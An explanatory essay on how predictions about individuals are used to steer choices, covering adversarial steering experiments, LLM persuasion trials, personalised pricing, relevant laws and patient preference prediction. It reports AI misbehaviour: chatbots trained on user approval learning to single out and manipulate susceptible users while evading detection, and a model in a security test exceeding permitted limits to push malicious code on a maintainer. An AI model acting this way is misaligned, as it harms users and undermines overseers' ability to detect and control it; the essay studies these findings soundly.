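*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that predicts a person's choices and uses those predictions to influence them. It is the clearest example of turning prediction into control, partly because the system learned how to influence people by training on simulated people, without instructions from the researchers on how to do it.

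### How the system learns to steer

In the first of three experiments, a player repeatedly chose between two squares. After each choice, a smiley face meant the player had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. The system's aim was to make the player choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't favor the target by giving it more rewards.

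The method has two training stages, followed by the test on real people:

1. Train a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played the game earlier, so that it predicts a player's next choice from their previous choices and rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues call this network the learner model.
2. Leave that network unchanged and train a second one, the adversary, in simulated games against it. The adversary earns a point each time the simulated player picks the target, and it adjusts its placement of rewards to earn more points.
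3. Use both networks with new people. The learner model keeps track of each person's choices, and the adversary uses this record to place the next rewards.

Practising on a simulation was necessary because the second stage took at least 100,000 training steps, far too many to run with people.

The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect if both squares had equal rewards. The adversary mainly did this by putting rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. Suppose it places the target's 25 rewards when the player has an 80% chance of choosing the target, and the other square's 25 rewards when the player has only a 20% chance of choosing that square. The player will find about 20 rewards on the target and 5 on the other square, and will reasonably conclude that the target gives more rewards.

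Thinking harder about these results would not help the player, because the results are misleading. A player who chose by coin toss would find about 12.5 rewards on each square and see that the squares paid equally. But that player would win no more money, since both players in this example collect 25 rewards on average. Someone can therefore steer a person's choices without making that person worse off.

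The adversary needed an accurate model of how people learn. The researchers trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but the model of human players only 58% of the time. It is less clear how much information about each individual the system needed. The learner model was the same for everyone and used only a player's choices and rewards in the current game. Dezfouli and colleagues do not appear to report how well the system would have steered people in this game without following their choices.

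### Inducing mistakes and winning trust

In the second experiment, the adversary steered people without any information about them as individuals. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of the total, but not for the rare kind. The adversary controlled only the order. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were already more likely to make errors. The effect is modest, but it shows that a good model of the average person can be enough to exploit a weakness.

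The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the player received 20 units and could send any amount to the adversary. That amount was tripled, and the adversary returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, especially when a player had sent little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this confidence trick in training, without anyone programming it in. The adversary earned significantly more from its 209 players than a partner that repaid random amounts.

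The researchers trained another adversary to equalize the two sides' total earnings, and it narrowed the gap. For example, if a player sent 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about 10, leaving each side with about 20. The same method can therefore be used for fair or selfish aims.

The learner model was trained only on ordinary play, so its predictions could be badly wrong if an adversary pushes people into situations that ordinary play seldom produces. This may be one reason people chose the target less often than simulated players did (70% of the time versus 76%).

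Later work suggests that mathematical models of choice can beat psychological know-how at this kind of steering. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition to compare the two in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Teams designed reward schedules for a similar game, and thousands of people made 100 choices each, according to *Behind RaCaS*, a competitor's account. Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that the quantitative models worked best. The most successful was CATIE, which outperformed both the standard learning models and the psychological strategies, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*.

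All these results come from repeated games with quick feedback. In the two-square game, players had no reason to prefer either square except the rewards, which the adversary controlled. People choosing a political party or a job already have reasons for their preference, and anyone who wants to change their choice usually has to offer new ones.

### Does personal information make arguments more persuasive?

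Trials can compare how well a language model persuades with and without information about the other person. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people took part in online debates of about ten minutes on issues such as school uniforms. Each defended an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

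| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with a human without personal data |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | 16% lower (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 22% higher (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 81% higher |

The much-quoted figure of 64.4% comes from the last result (1.812/2.812). It means that if we compare one debate against GPT-4 with personal data and one against a human without it, leaving out ties, GPT-4 will be more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The figure is easy to misread as the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

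Salvi and colleagues also originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it, but they withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* published in September 2026 because of a calculation error. Personal data increased the odds by an estimated 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, so the trial can't establish that personal data helped.

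A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation helps a little. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation without personalisation moved them 8.5 points on average. Personal information added 0.43 points, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64, which was less than the effect of other changes the study tested.

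| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of one written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |

The comparisons have different starting points, so the rows show only rough relative sizes.

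After the correction, the two studies hardly conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates against GPT-4 with personal data and 150 without, so their results fit anything from no benefit to a very large one. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a small benefit. They also tried harder to personalise, giving the models people's own explanations of their views and, in one method, training a separate model to choose the reply it predicted would persuade each person most. That model is the closest equivalent to Dezfouli and colleagues' learner model, but no method of personalisation added more than one point.

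### Why the gain is so small

Personalisation can help only if different arguments work on different people. Suppose one message moves half the population by 9 points and the other half by 8, and a second message does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves them 8.5 points on average. Always choosing the better message for each person raises the average only to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues think their results support the view that people respond to arguments in much the same way, as in this example.

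But a poor predictor could produce the same result even if people differed enormously. Suppose each message moves half the population by 17 points and does nothing to the rest. Sending everyone the same message would then move people by 8.5 points on average. If a model picks the right message for each person 53% of the time, the average rises to 9.0 (0.53 × 17), while a perfect predictor would raise it to 17. The small gain alone can't show whether people are alike or the models failed to tell them apart. The second possibility deserves more attention, since digital twins often miss stable differences between people.

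Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to people's attributes worked no better than its generic ones. They suggest that the best argument may depend on the issue rather than the audience, or that GPT-4's picture of what different groups believe may have been wrong. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they add that better models might make more effective use of personal data and that their result may be a lower bound.

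Detailed records of a person's reactions may be more useful than demographic facts. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) asked 301 young smokers to rate messages about quitting. Digital twins given each person's profile and seven of their earlier ratings predicted the exact rating of a new message 45% to 49% of the time, while the other methods reached at most 39%. However, a message that a smoker rates as helpful may not help them quit.

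### Recent trials of personalised persuasion

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives little reason to think that personalisation reliably makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barrier. An AI assistant then gave them arguments against the experts' view. Some versions explained these arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some used a warm tone. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive, though the version with both tailoring and warmth did about as well. Either one alone made the assistant less persuasive.

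The tailored assistant told participants that it would base its explanations on their background. This may have irritated some of them, and subtler tailoring might work better. But most people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used, so changing their decision did not require information about them.

Misjudging a person can make a message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, while messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less. A company with an inaccurate model of its customers might do better to send them all the same message.

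The apparent benefits of personalisation can also disappear with a proper control group. Yazan and colleagues describe research by Lin and others in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three political experiments, but there was no significant difference in a fourth that included people who received no personalised replies. There is also less evidence than the attention to this subject suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

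Language models are very persuasive even without a model of the person they are talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics and could win £1,000 bonuses. The systems seem to have won mainly because they can produce a lot of relevant information very quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

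Most of these trials measure opinions rather than choices. In the experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. A system could get better at making people agree with it without gaining as much influence over what they do.

### Assistants with hidden aims

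Debate opponents are open about wanting to change someone's mind, but people expect an assistant to be on their side. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when it is not. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as conflicts with others. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

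One assistant tried to help the participant. A second secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third had a similar hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

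The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the second, but the difference is large either way. The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches, so a company would not need an expert in manipulation to build such an assistant.

These results probably overstate how easily an assistant could mislead people about their own affairs. The choices were hypothetical, so a bad decision had no consequences for participants, and they had little information besides what the assistant told them. People spending their own money could check reviews or ask a friend. But it is realistic, and worrying, that most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful and that only 13% to 29% of those choosing products mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more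 people may have noticed one.

The trial does not show that a system could easily pick out vulnerable people in advance. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in the purchase scenarios, but the links with unemployment and trust in AI were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

### Learning to manipulate from users' approval

Sabour and colleagues told their assistants to manipulate people, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model could learn to do so without being told. They trained chatbots to earn approval from users simulated by language models. Some of these users would approve of harmful replies, such as encouragement for a destructive habit, while others would reject them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise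 and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to harmful replies and approve of 90% of them, while everyone else approves of 20%. All users approve of 70% of sound replies. Giving everyone harmful replies would get about 21% approval. Giving them only to the susceptible users would get 70.4%, slightly more than the 70% from giving everyone sound replies. The overall gain is tiny, but training responds to each conversation, and harmful replies are more likely to win approval in every conversation with a susceptible user.

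This is a kind of individual prediction, because the chatbot has to distinguish users who would welcome a harmful reply from those who would reject it. It is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, testers who sample 50 conversations at random have a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98⁵⁰). Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering out harmful replies with another language model. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

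The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Real people vary in more complicated ways and may be harder for a model to sort. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes studies of a related problem in real users, who sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. She argues that training on short-term preferences may favour features that harm users later.

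A system may also manipulate someone as a means to an unrelated goal. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in one of the institute's tests. The model went beyond what the testers had permitted and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

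### What makes influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion because it is hidden and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. On their view, it threatens autonomy because people cannot treat their choices as fully their own if someone has secretly shaped them. The account fits the two-square game well, since players did not know the system was timing the rewards to exploit how they learned.

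The usual objection is that some manipulation is obvious. A man whose mother says he never visits may know that she is trying to make him feel guilty and still give in. Cass Sunstein's *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. But this definition does not easily cover the two-square game, because the adversary can succeed with players who reflect carefully on their winnings.

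Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) argues that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator regards as faulty. This account explains why a sincere but mistaken adviser is not a manipulator. It is harder to apply to the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study, because it is doubtful that a chatbot regards anything as faulty, and its developers wanted only satisfied users.

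Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) seems better suited to such systems. On this account, influence is manipulative if the influencer aims at an effect without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to the other person. A chatbot trained only for approval and the trust-game adversary both fit this description. A very persuasive political chatbot might also fit, even if it argues its case openly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that if all the most persuasive methods they tested were combined, 30% of the factual claims in the resulting conversations would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

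Klenk's account may be too broad, because it could also cover a lawyer who argues only to win. But it makes sense of a distinction Simon (2026) draws in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses this process by deceiving them. A reason is much less useful to people who cannot tell whether it is true.

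None of these accounts treats knowledge of the person as manipulative in itself. A nurse who knows that a patient fears needles may use that knowledge to calm the patient before an injection they want. If the nurse used the same fear to frighten the patient out of making a complaint, most people would call it manipulation. Both uses depend on the same information, so restricting access to it would prevent the helpful use as well as the manipulative one.

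### Do disclosure and time to reflect protect people?

Telling people only that they are talking to an AI reveals little about any manipulation, so it may not end manipulation that depends on being hidden. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three quarters of the people facing GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human. This is only a correlation. People may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or may have guessed that a well-argued case came from one. Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied more on an AI assistant, though they did not trust it more.

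Disclosing the system's aim would be more useful. A shopper who knows that an assistant earns a commission on one product can give less weight to its advice about that product. But developers cannot disclose an aim they do not know about, and they might not know that a chatbot has learned to manipulate 2% of its users.

Feeling well treated by an AI does not protect people from being misled by it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People whose model argued for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people whose model argued against it.

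Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards are better than vigilance because they don't require the listener to notice anything wrong, though someone else must know what the system said to correct it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. The rest may have faded because people forgot rather than because they reflected, and it fades too late for someone who has already voted or bought something. A cooling-off period would be more useful if people spent it looking for information that the persuader does not control. The player of the two-square game could think for a week and still prefer the target square, but making a few choices by coin toss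 would start to show them how the two squares actually compare.

### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The first of its two relevant bans applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
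- It thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same tests of objective or effect and of harm, but does not require a manipulative technique. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

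Because an effect is enough, a company can't escape the ban simply by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" makes this less clear for a chatbot that learned to manipulate during training. In its guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission says the ban can cover such a system even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. This reading seems right, since otherwise the companies that tested their systems least would have the best defence.

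The harm test excludes much of what philosophers would call manipulation. The two-square game would fall well short of the harm required, because players lost at most a few cents. So, probably, would an assistant that talks someone into a slightly worse phone contract, and the act's preamble says that lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The preamble does allow for harm that accumulates over time, so small losses could count if they add up. But if the aim is to protect autonomy, it is odd that the law does nothing about a system that secretly controls someone's choices without leaving them much worse off.

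The list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness, low self-esteem and gullibility, traits that a chatbot might learn to recognise. The second ban would protect a person with these traits only if the traits came with age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Otherwise a regulator would have to use the first ban and prove that the technique was manipulative.

Showing that someone would have decided differently requires predicting an individual's decision. In the purchase scenarios in Sabour and colleagues' trial, giving the assistant a hidden aim raised the share of harmful switches by 27 to 33 percentage points. This is good evidence that the assistant changed many decisions, but we can't tell which ones, because some people switched to a harmful option even with the helpful assistant. The ban also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, so such a comparison might be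 enough for a regulator, but it would be much less useful to a customer trying to prove that an assistant had caused their own bad decision.

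## Offers and prices set from predictions about each customer

A seller can profit from predicting a customer without changing that customer's mind. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give for something. Suppose three people would pay up to $10, $14 and $20 for the same item, which costs the seller nothing to supply. A single price of $20 brings in $20, a price of $14 brings in $28, and a price of $10 brings in $30, so the best single price is $10. A seller who knew each person's limit could charge each of them that amount and bring in $44.

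| Buyer's limit | Pays under one price | Pays under personal prices | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $14 | $10 | $14 | $4 |
| $20 | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Revenue | $30 | $44 | |

The seller's extra $14 comes entirely out of the buyers' pockets.

Real predictions are never this accurate, and personal prices based on rough ones can benefit most buyers while leaving buyers as a whole worse off. Suppose each item costs the seller $5. The best single price is then $14, which earns $18 in profit and leaves the first person without the item. A seller who can only estimate the three limits would charge a little less than each estimate, because asking too much loses the sale. If those prices are $9, $13 and $18, the profit rises to $25. Two of the three people are $1 better off than under the single price, while the third pays $4 more. The buyers' combined surplus, the difference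 between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, falls from $6 to $4.

### A field experiment with personal prices

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) found much the same pattern at ZipRecruiter, an American website that employers pay monthly to find job applicants. In September 2015, the site quoted each of 7,867 businesses one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Its usual price was $99.

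While registering, each business had answered questions about such things as its location, the job and the benefits on offer. The researchers turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables, and used them to estimate each business's chance of subscribing at any price p:

chance of subscribing = e^(a − bp) / (1 + e^(a − bp))

Here a is higher for businesses that want the service more, and b is higher for those more sensitive to price. Suppose that raising the price from $99 to $299 would cut one business's chance of subscribing from 30% to 5%, and another's from 30% to 20%. Expected revenue would fall from about $30 to $15 for the first business and rise from about $30 to $60 for the second. Of these two prices, the site should quote the first business $99 and the second $299.

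Two months later, Dubé and Misra tested the method on about 5,300 new businesses. ZipRecruiter capped prices at $499 and chose $249 as the single price for comparison. Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue was close to profit.

| Pricing | Predicted revenue per potential customer | Revenue in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | $25.09 | $22.57 |
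| $249 for everyone | – | $37.79 |
| $327 for everyone (best single price) | $39.01 | – |
| Personal prices up to $499 | $42.21 | $41.59 |
| Personal prices without a limit | $46.57 | – |

Personal prices would raise profit by a predicted 19% over the best single price. But that prediction includes quotes as high as $6,292, and about a quarter of the recommended prices were above anything the researchers had tried. With the $499 limit, the predicted gain is 8%. In the second experiment, personal prices earned 10% more than charging everyone $249, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). Charging everyone more, which requires no predictions about individuals, accounted for four fifths of the improvement over the old $99 price.

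The model was also no better than a naive rule at predicting who would subscribe. It was correct for 76.9% of the businesses held back for testing, but only about 23% of businesses subscribed, averaged over the ten prices, so always predicting "no" would have been correct about 77% of the time. The model was still useful because a seller needs to know how a customer's chance of buying changes with the price. If a business's chance of subscribing falls from 30% to 20% when the price rises, the prediction is "no" at both prices, but the seller needs the size of the fall to decide what to charge. A company may therefore still be able to profit from predictions that have a low accuracy score.

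Personal prices would have been below $327 for 63% of the businesses, and these tended to be smaller firms. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, cites this result to argue that personal pricing works much like discounts for price-sensitive customers. The argument depends on what the seller would otherwise charge. None of the businesses would have paid less than the old price of $99. Compared with charging everyone $327, uncapped personal prices would have cut the buyers' combined surplus by 25%. ZipRecruiter settled on $249 for everyone. Compared with that price, even personal prices capped at $499 would have cut the surplus by 11%.

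In several of Dubé and Misra's simulations, withholding some of the businesses' answers from the model left buyers even worse off than when it had all of them, so a privacy law that removes one kind of data could harm buyers. It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary shoppers. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that setting prices from demographic facts would have raised Netflix's profits by only 0.8%.

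### Tailored offers at a bank

Companies can also keep the price the same and tailor the message. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two field experiments with about 330,000 bank customers. Researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman built digital twins from customers' account and spending records, and used them to choose how to present two offers. The bank's existing models helped select which customers to contact.

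Compared with the bank's usual messages, the new process increased the number of people who took a credit card by 6% and the number who moved their salary payments to the bank by 25%. The credit card result was only marginally significant. Both increases are relative, so if 2% of customers would normally have accepted each offer, the new process would raise that to 2.12% for the credit card and 2.5% for the salary payments.

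The experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the twins, because customers in the new process also received more varied messages, and some may have responded to the variety itself. A third group that received equally varied messages, assigned at random, would have separated the two effects. It is also unclear whether a simpler program using the same spending records could have chosen the messages equally well. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors, so an independent repetition would be especially valuable.

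Still, the trial is unusual in having measured what customers did. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how digital twins perform in real marketing. The twins that did poorly at predicting people's responses to new surveys had no spending records to work from, so their results don't show whether a bank's twins can work.

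### Sellers' claims of accuracy

Companies that sell predictions often report much higher accuracy than academic researchers do. In November 2026, the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, a model that builds psychological profiles from interviews, emails and calls. The company says the model's predictions are 90% accurate and that it checked the model against established psychological assessments and people's later behaviour (*Can AI predict human behaviour?*, MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

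A score of about 90% can be easy to reach. At $399 a month, only 11% of the businesses in Dubé and Misra's first experiment subscribed, so a program that always predicted a refusal would have been right 89% of the time. A model that matches a psychological assessment may also still fail to predict what someone will buy. To support the claim, millionways would need to say in advance which behaviour it was predicting, test the model on new people, and publish the model's mistakes, with a simple rule's score for comparison.

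The company also cites a 37% return for a trading strategy based on the model's analysis of corporate communications such as earnings calls. That figure comes from testing and excludes trading costs, and the launch included no live results for the hedge fund that uses the strategy. Inferring personality from language has some scientific basis, but in an analysis of more than 85,000 people cited by MoveTheNeedle.news, counts of different kinds of words explained only about 5% of the variation in self-reported personality. A modern model may extract more than word counts do, but millionways would need to demonstrate that.

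*Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes*, by the consultancy Bain & Company, reports that digital twins of customers replicated about 90% of the key outcomes of a client's earlier market study. Those outcomes include the average importance of different product features, which describes the group rather than any individual. Group results may be enough for designing a product, but they are not evidence that a company could set a price for each buyer.

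### How common are personal prices?

ZipRecruiter's experiment shows that personal pricing is possible, but much less evidence shows how many companies use it. In July 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began studying companies that supply pricing tools. Early staff findings from the FTC (2025) draw on documents from six of these companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Some tools set prices for a whole group of stores, while others can use one person's browsing and purchases to decide whether to offer them a promotion. For example, a pharmacy could withhold a discount from regular customers because they would probably buy the product anyway.

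In *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), the law firm BCLP points out that the FTC staff's cases were all hypothetical. Some of the companies also denied that their tools set individual prices. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against releasing the findings, arguing that staff still had much to do to establish the effects on prices.

Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which in October 2026 ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. The inquiry also covers what some of them pay drivers and couriers. It is a study, not a finding of wrongdoing (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The companies have 45 days to respond, so their answers are not due until about mid-December. The FTC wants to know whether prices depend on "analysis of personal data by superintelligence algorithms" (Smalley, 2026,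 *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Dubé and Misra personalized prices using only a dozen answers from a registration form and a fairly standard statistical method.

Most public examples involve something cruder than individual prediction, such as pricing by region. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a San Francisco reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest were offered lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms. A whistleblower's claim about a ride-sharing company comes closer to individual prediction. The company's app allegedly charged people more when their phone batteries were low and they might have no other way home. The supermarket chain Kroger collects detailed data on its shoppers but denies using personal data to set prices.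 Smalley concludes that many people suspect grocery stores, airlines and ride-sharing companies of personal pricing, but public evidence is limited.

Two shoppers can also see different prices because a company is running a random test, so a price gap alone doesn't prove that the company used personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and other groups found that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, was showing volunteers different prices for the same items at the same store. Instacart said that it had assigned the prices at random without using personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. In ZipRecruiter's first experiment, one business might have paid $19 and another $399 for the same service, before the researchers had made any predictions about either.

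An investigator could distinguish personal pricing from random price testing by requesting many quotes and changing one personal detail at a time. If the price changes with the detail, the company is using that detail. If quotes vary just as much between identical profiles, the company is probably testing prices at random. But a random test can be the first step towards personal pricing. Dubé and Misra used one to learn which businesses would accept a higher price. A company could truthfully say that its test used no personal data and later combine the results with what it knows about each customer.

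### Disclosure laws and bans

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, allows businesses to set prices using an algorithm and a consumer's personal data but, with some exceptions, requires them to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The business does not have to disclose which data it used, what it predicted or what other customers pay.

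Other lawmakers have gone further and banned what critics call surveillance pricing. Smalley reports that by mid-November 2026, New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and the city of Seattle had passed bans, and New York City's council had approved one by 44 to 5. New York State's legislature passed a ban in June, but the governor had not signed it.

The bans differ in scope. New Jersey's law applies to groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026), and covers personal data that shops collect online or through in-store cameras and sensors. It also bars shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year, as PYMNTS reports in *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). These labels let a shop change its prices quickly, but on their own they don't let it charge each shopper a different price, because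 everyone at the shelf sees the same number.

Discounts are the hardest part to regulate. New York City's ban exempts genuine and transparent discounts, including loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans. A ban on all discounts would be unpopular and hurt people with little money. But a seller could set a list price of $20 and privately send two of the three buyers in the earlier example coupons for $10 and $6, producing the same personal prices. So the ban's effect will depend on how strictly the city interprets "transparent".

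### Does a notice amount to consent?

A purchase is arguably consensual because the buyer knows the price and can refuse it. Someone who pays $20 for an item they value at $20 has not been tricked about the item and is still acting on their own reasons. Personal pricing therefore seems less of a threat to autonomy than the hidden steering in the two-square game.

The buyer has not given informed consent to the use of the prediction. Under New York's law, all three buyers in the example would see the same notice, so the one paying $20 could not learn from it that someone else was paying $10. Thinking carefully about the purchase wouldn't help either, because the buyer would correctly conclude that the item was worth $20 to them, as the seller had predicted.

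Customers may also be unable to find out how their price is set. Dubé and Misra explain that ZipRecruiter did not publish its prices and that a business had to register to get a quote. The formula was too complicated for a customer to work out which answers would lower the price. A business that lied would also have risked getting less suitable applicants, because the site used the same answers to find suitable ones. The businesses gave this information knowingly, but they may not have expected it to determine what they paid. MoveTheNeedle.news raises a similar concern about people who agree to have a call recorded for quality control but do not expect the company to analyse their motives.

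George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Smalley that shoppers used to be essentially anonymous when a shop set its prices. They are losing that advantage. When people haggle, each side has to guess the other's limit, but a company with a good model can estimate the buyer's limit while keeping its own secret. This matters most when the company is predicting how badly the buyer needs something. For example, a passenger whose phone battery is nearly empty may fully understand the fare and accept it because there is no other way home.

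A better notice would show the standard price next to the personal one and list the data behind the difference. The buyer paying $20 could see whether others usually paid less, and shop elsewhere. Giving buyers a right to refuse personal pricing would not be enough if the seller could choose the standard price freely. The seller in the first example could set the standard price at $20 and offer the other two buyers personal prices of $10 and $14. They would accept, the third buyer would gain nothing by refusing, and the seller would still collect $44.

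## Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Some ethicists want to use prediction on behalf of patients whom illness or injury has left unable to decide. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her with severe brain damage. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

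When a patient can't make a medical decision, a surrogate decides for them. In many countries, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they could, and a moral claim, that the surrogate should decide the same way. A prediction can help only with the factual question.

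An advance directive, in which people state their wishes about treatment while they still can, sometimes makes prediction unnecessary. But most people never write one, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. Surrogates play a part in more than three quarters of end-of-life situations, according to *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025).

### How often relatives are right

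Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate guessed correctly, so researchers use imaginary cases. They might ask someone who is still able to make decisions to imagine being in a coma after a stroke, on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking. That person says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and a relative separately predicts the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had picked were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

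*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies involving cognitive impairment, reports a similar median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from discussing treatment beforehand, but the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were significantly more accurate.

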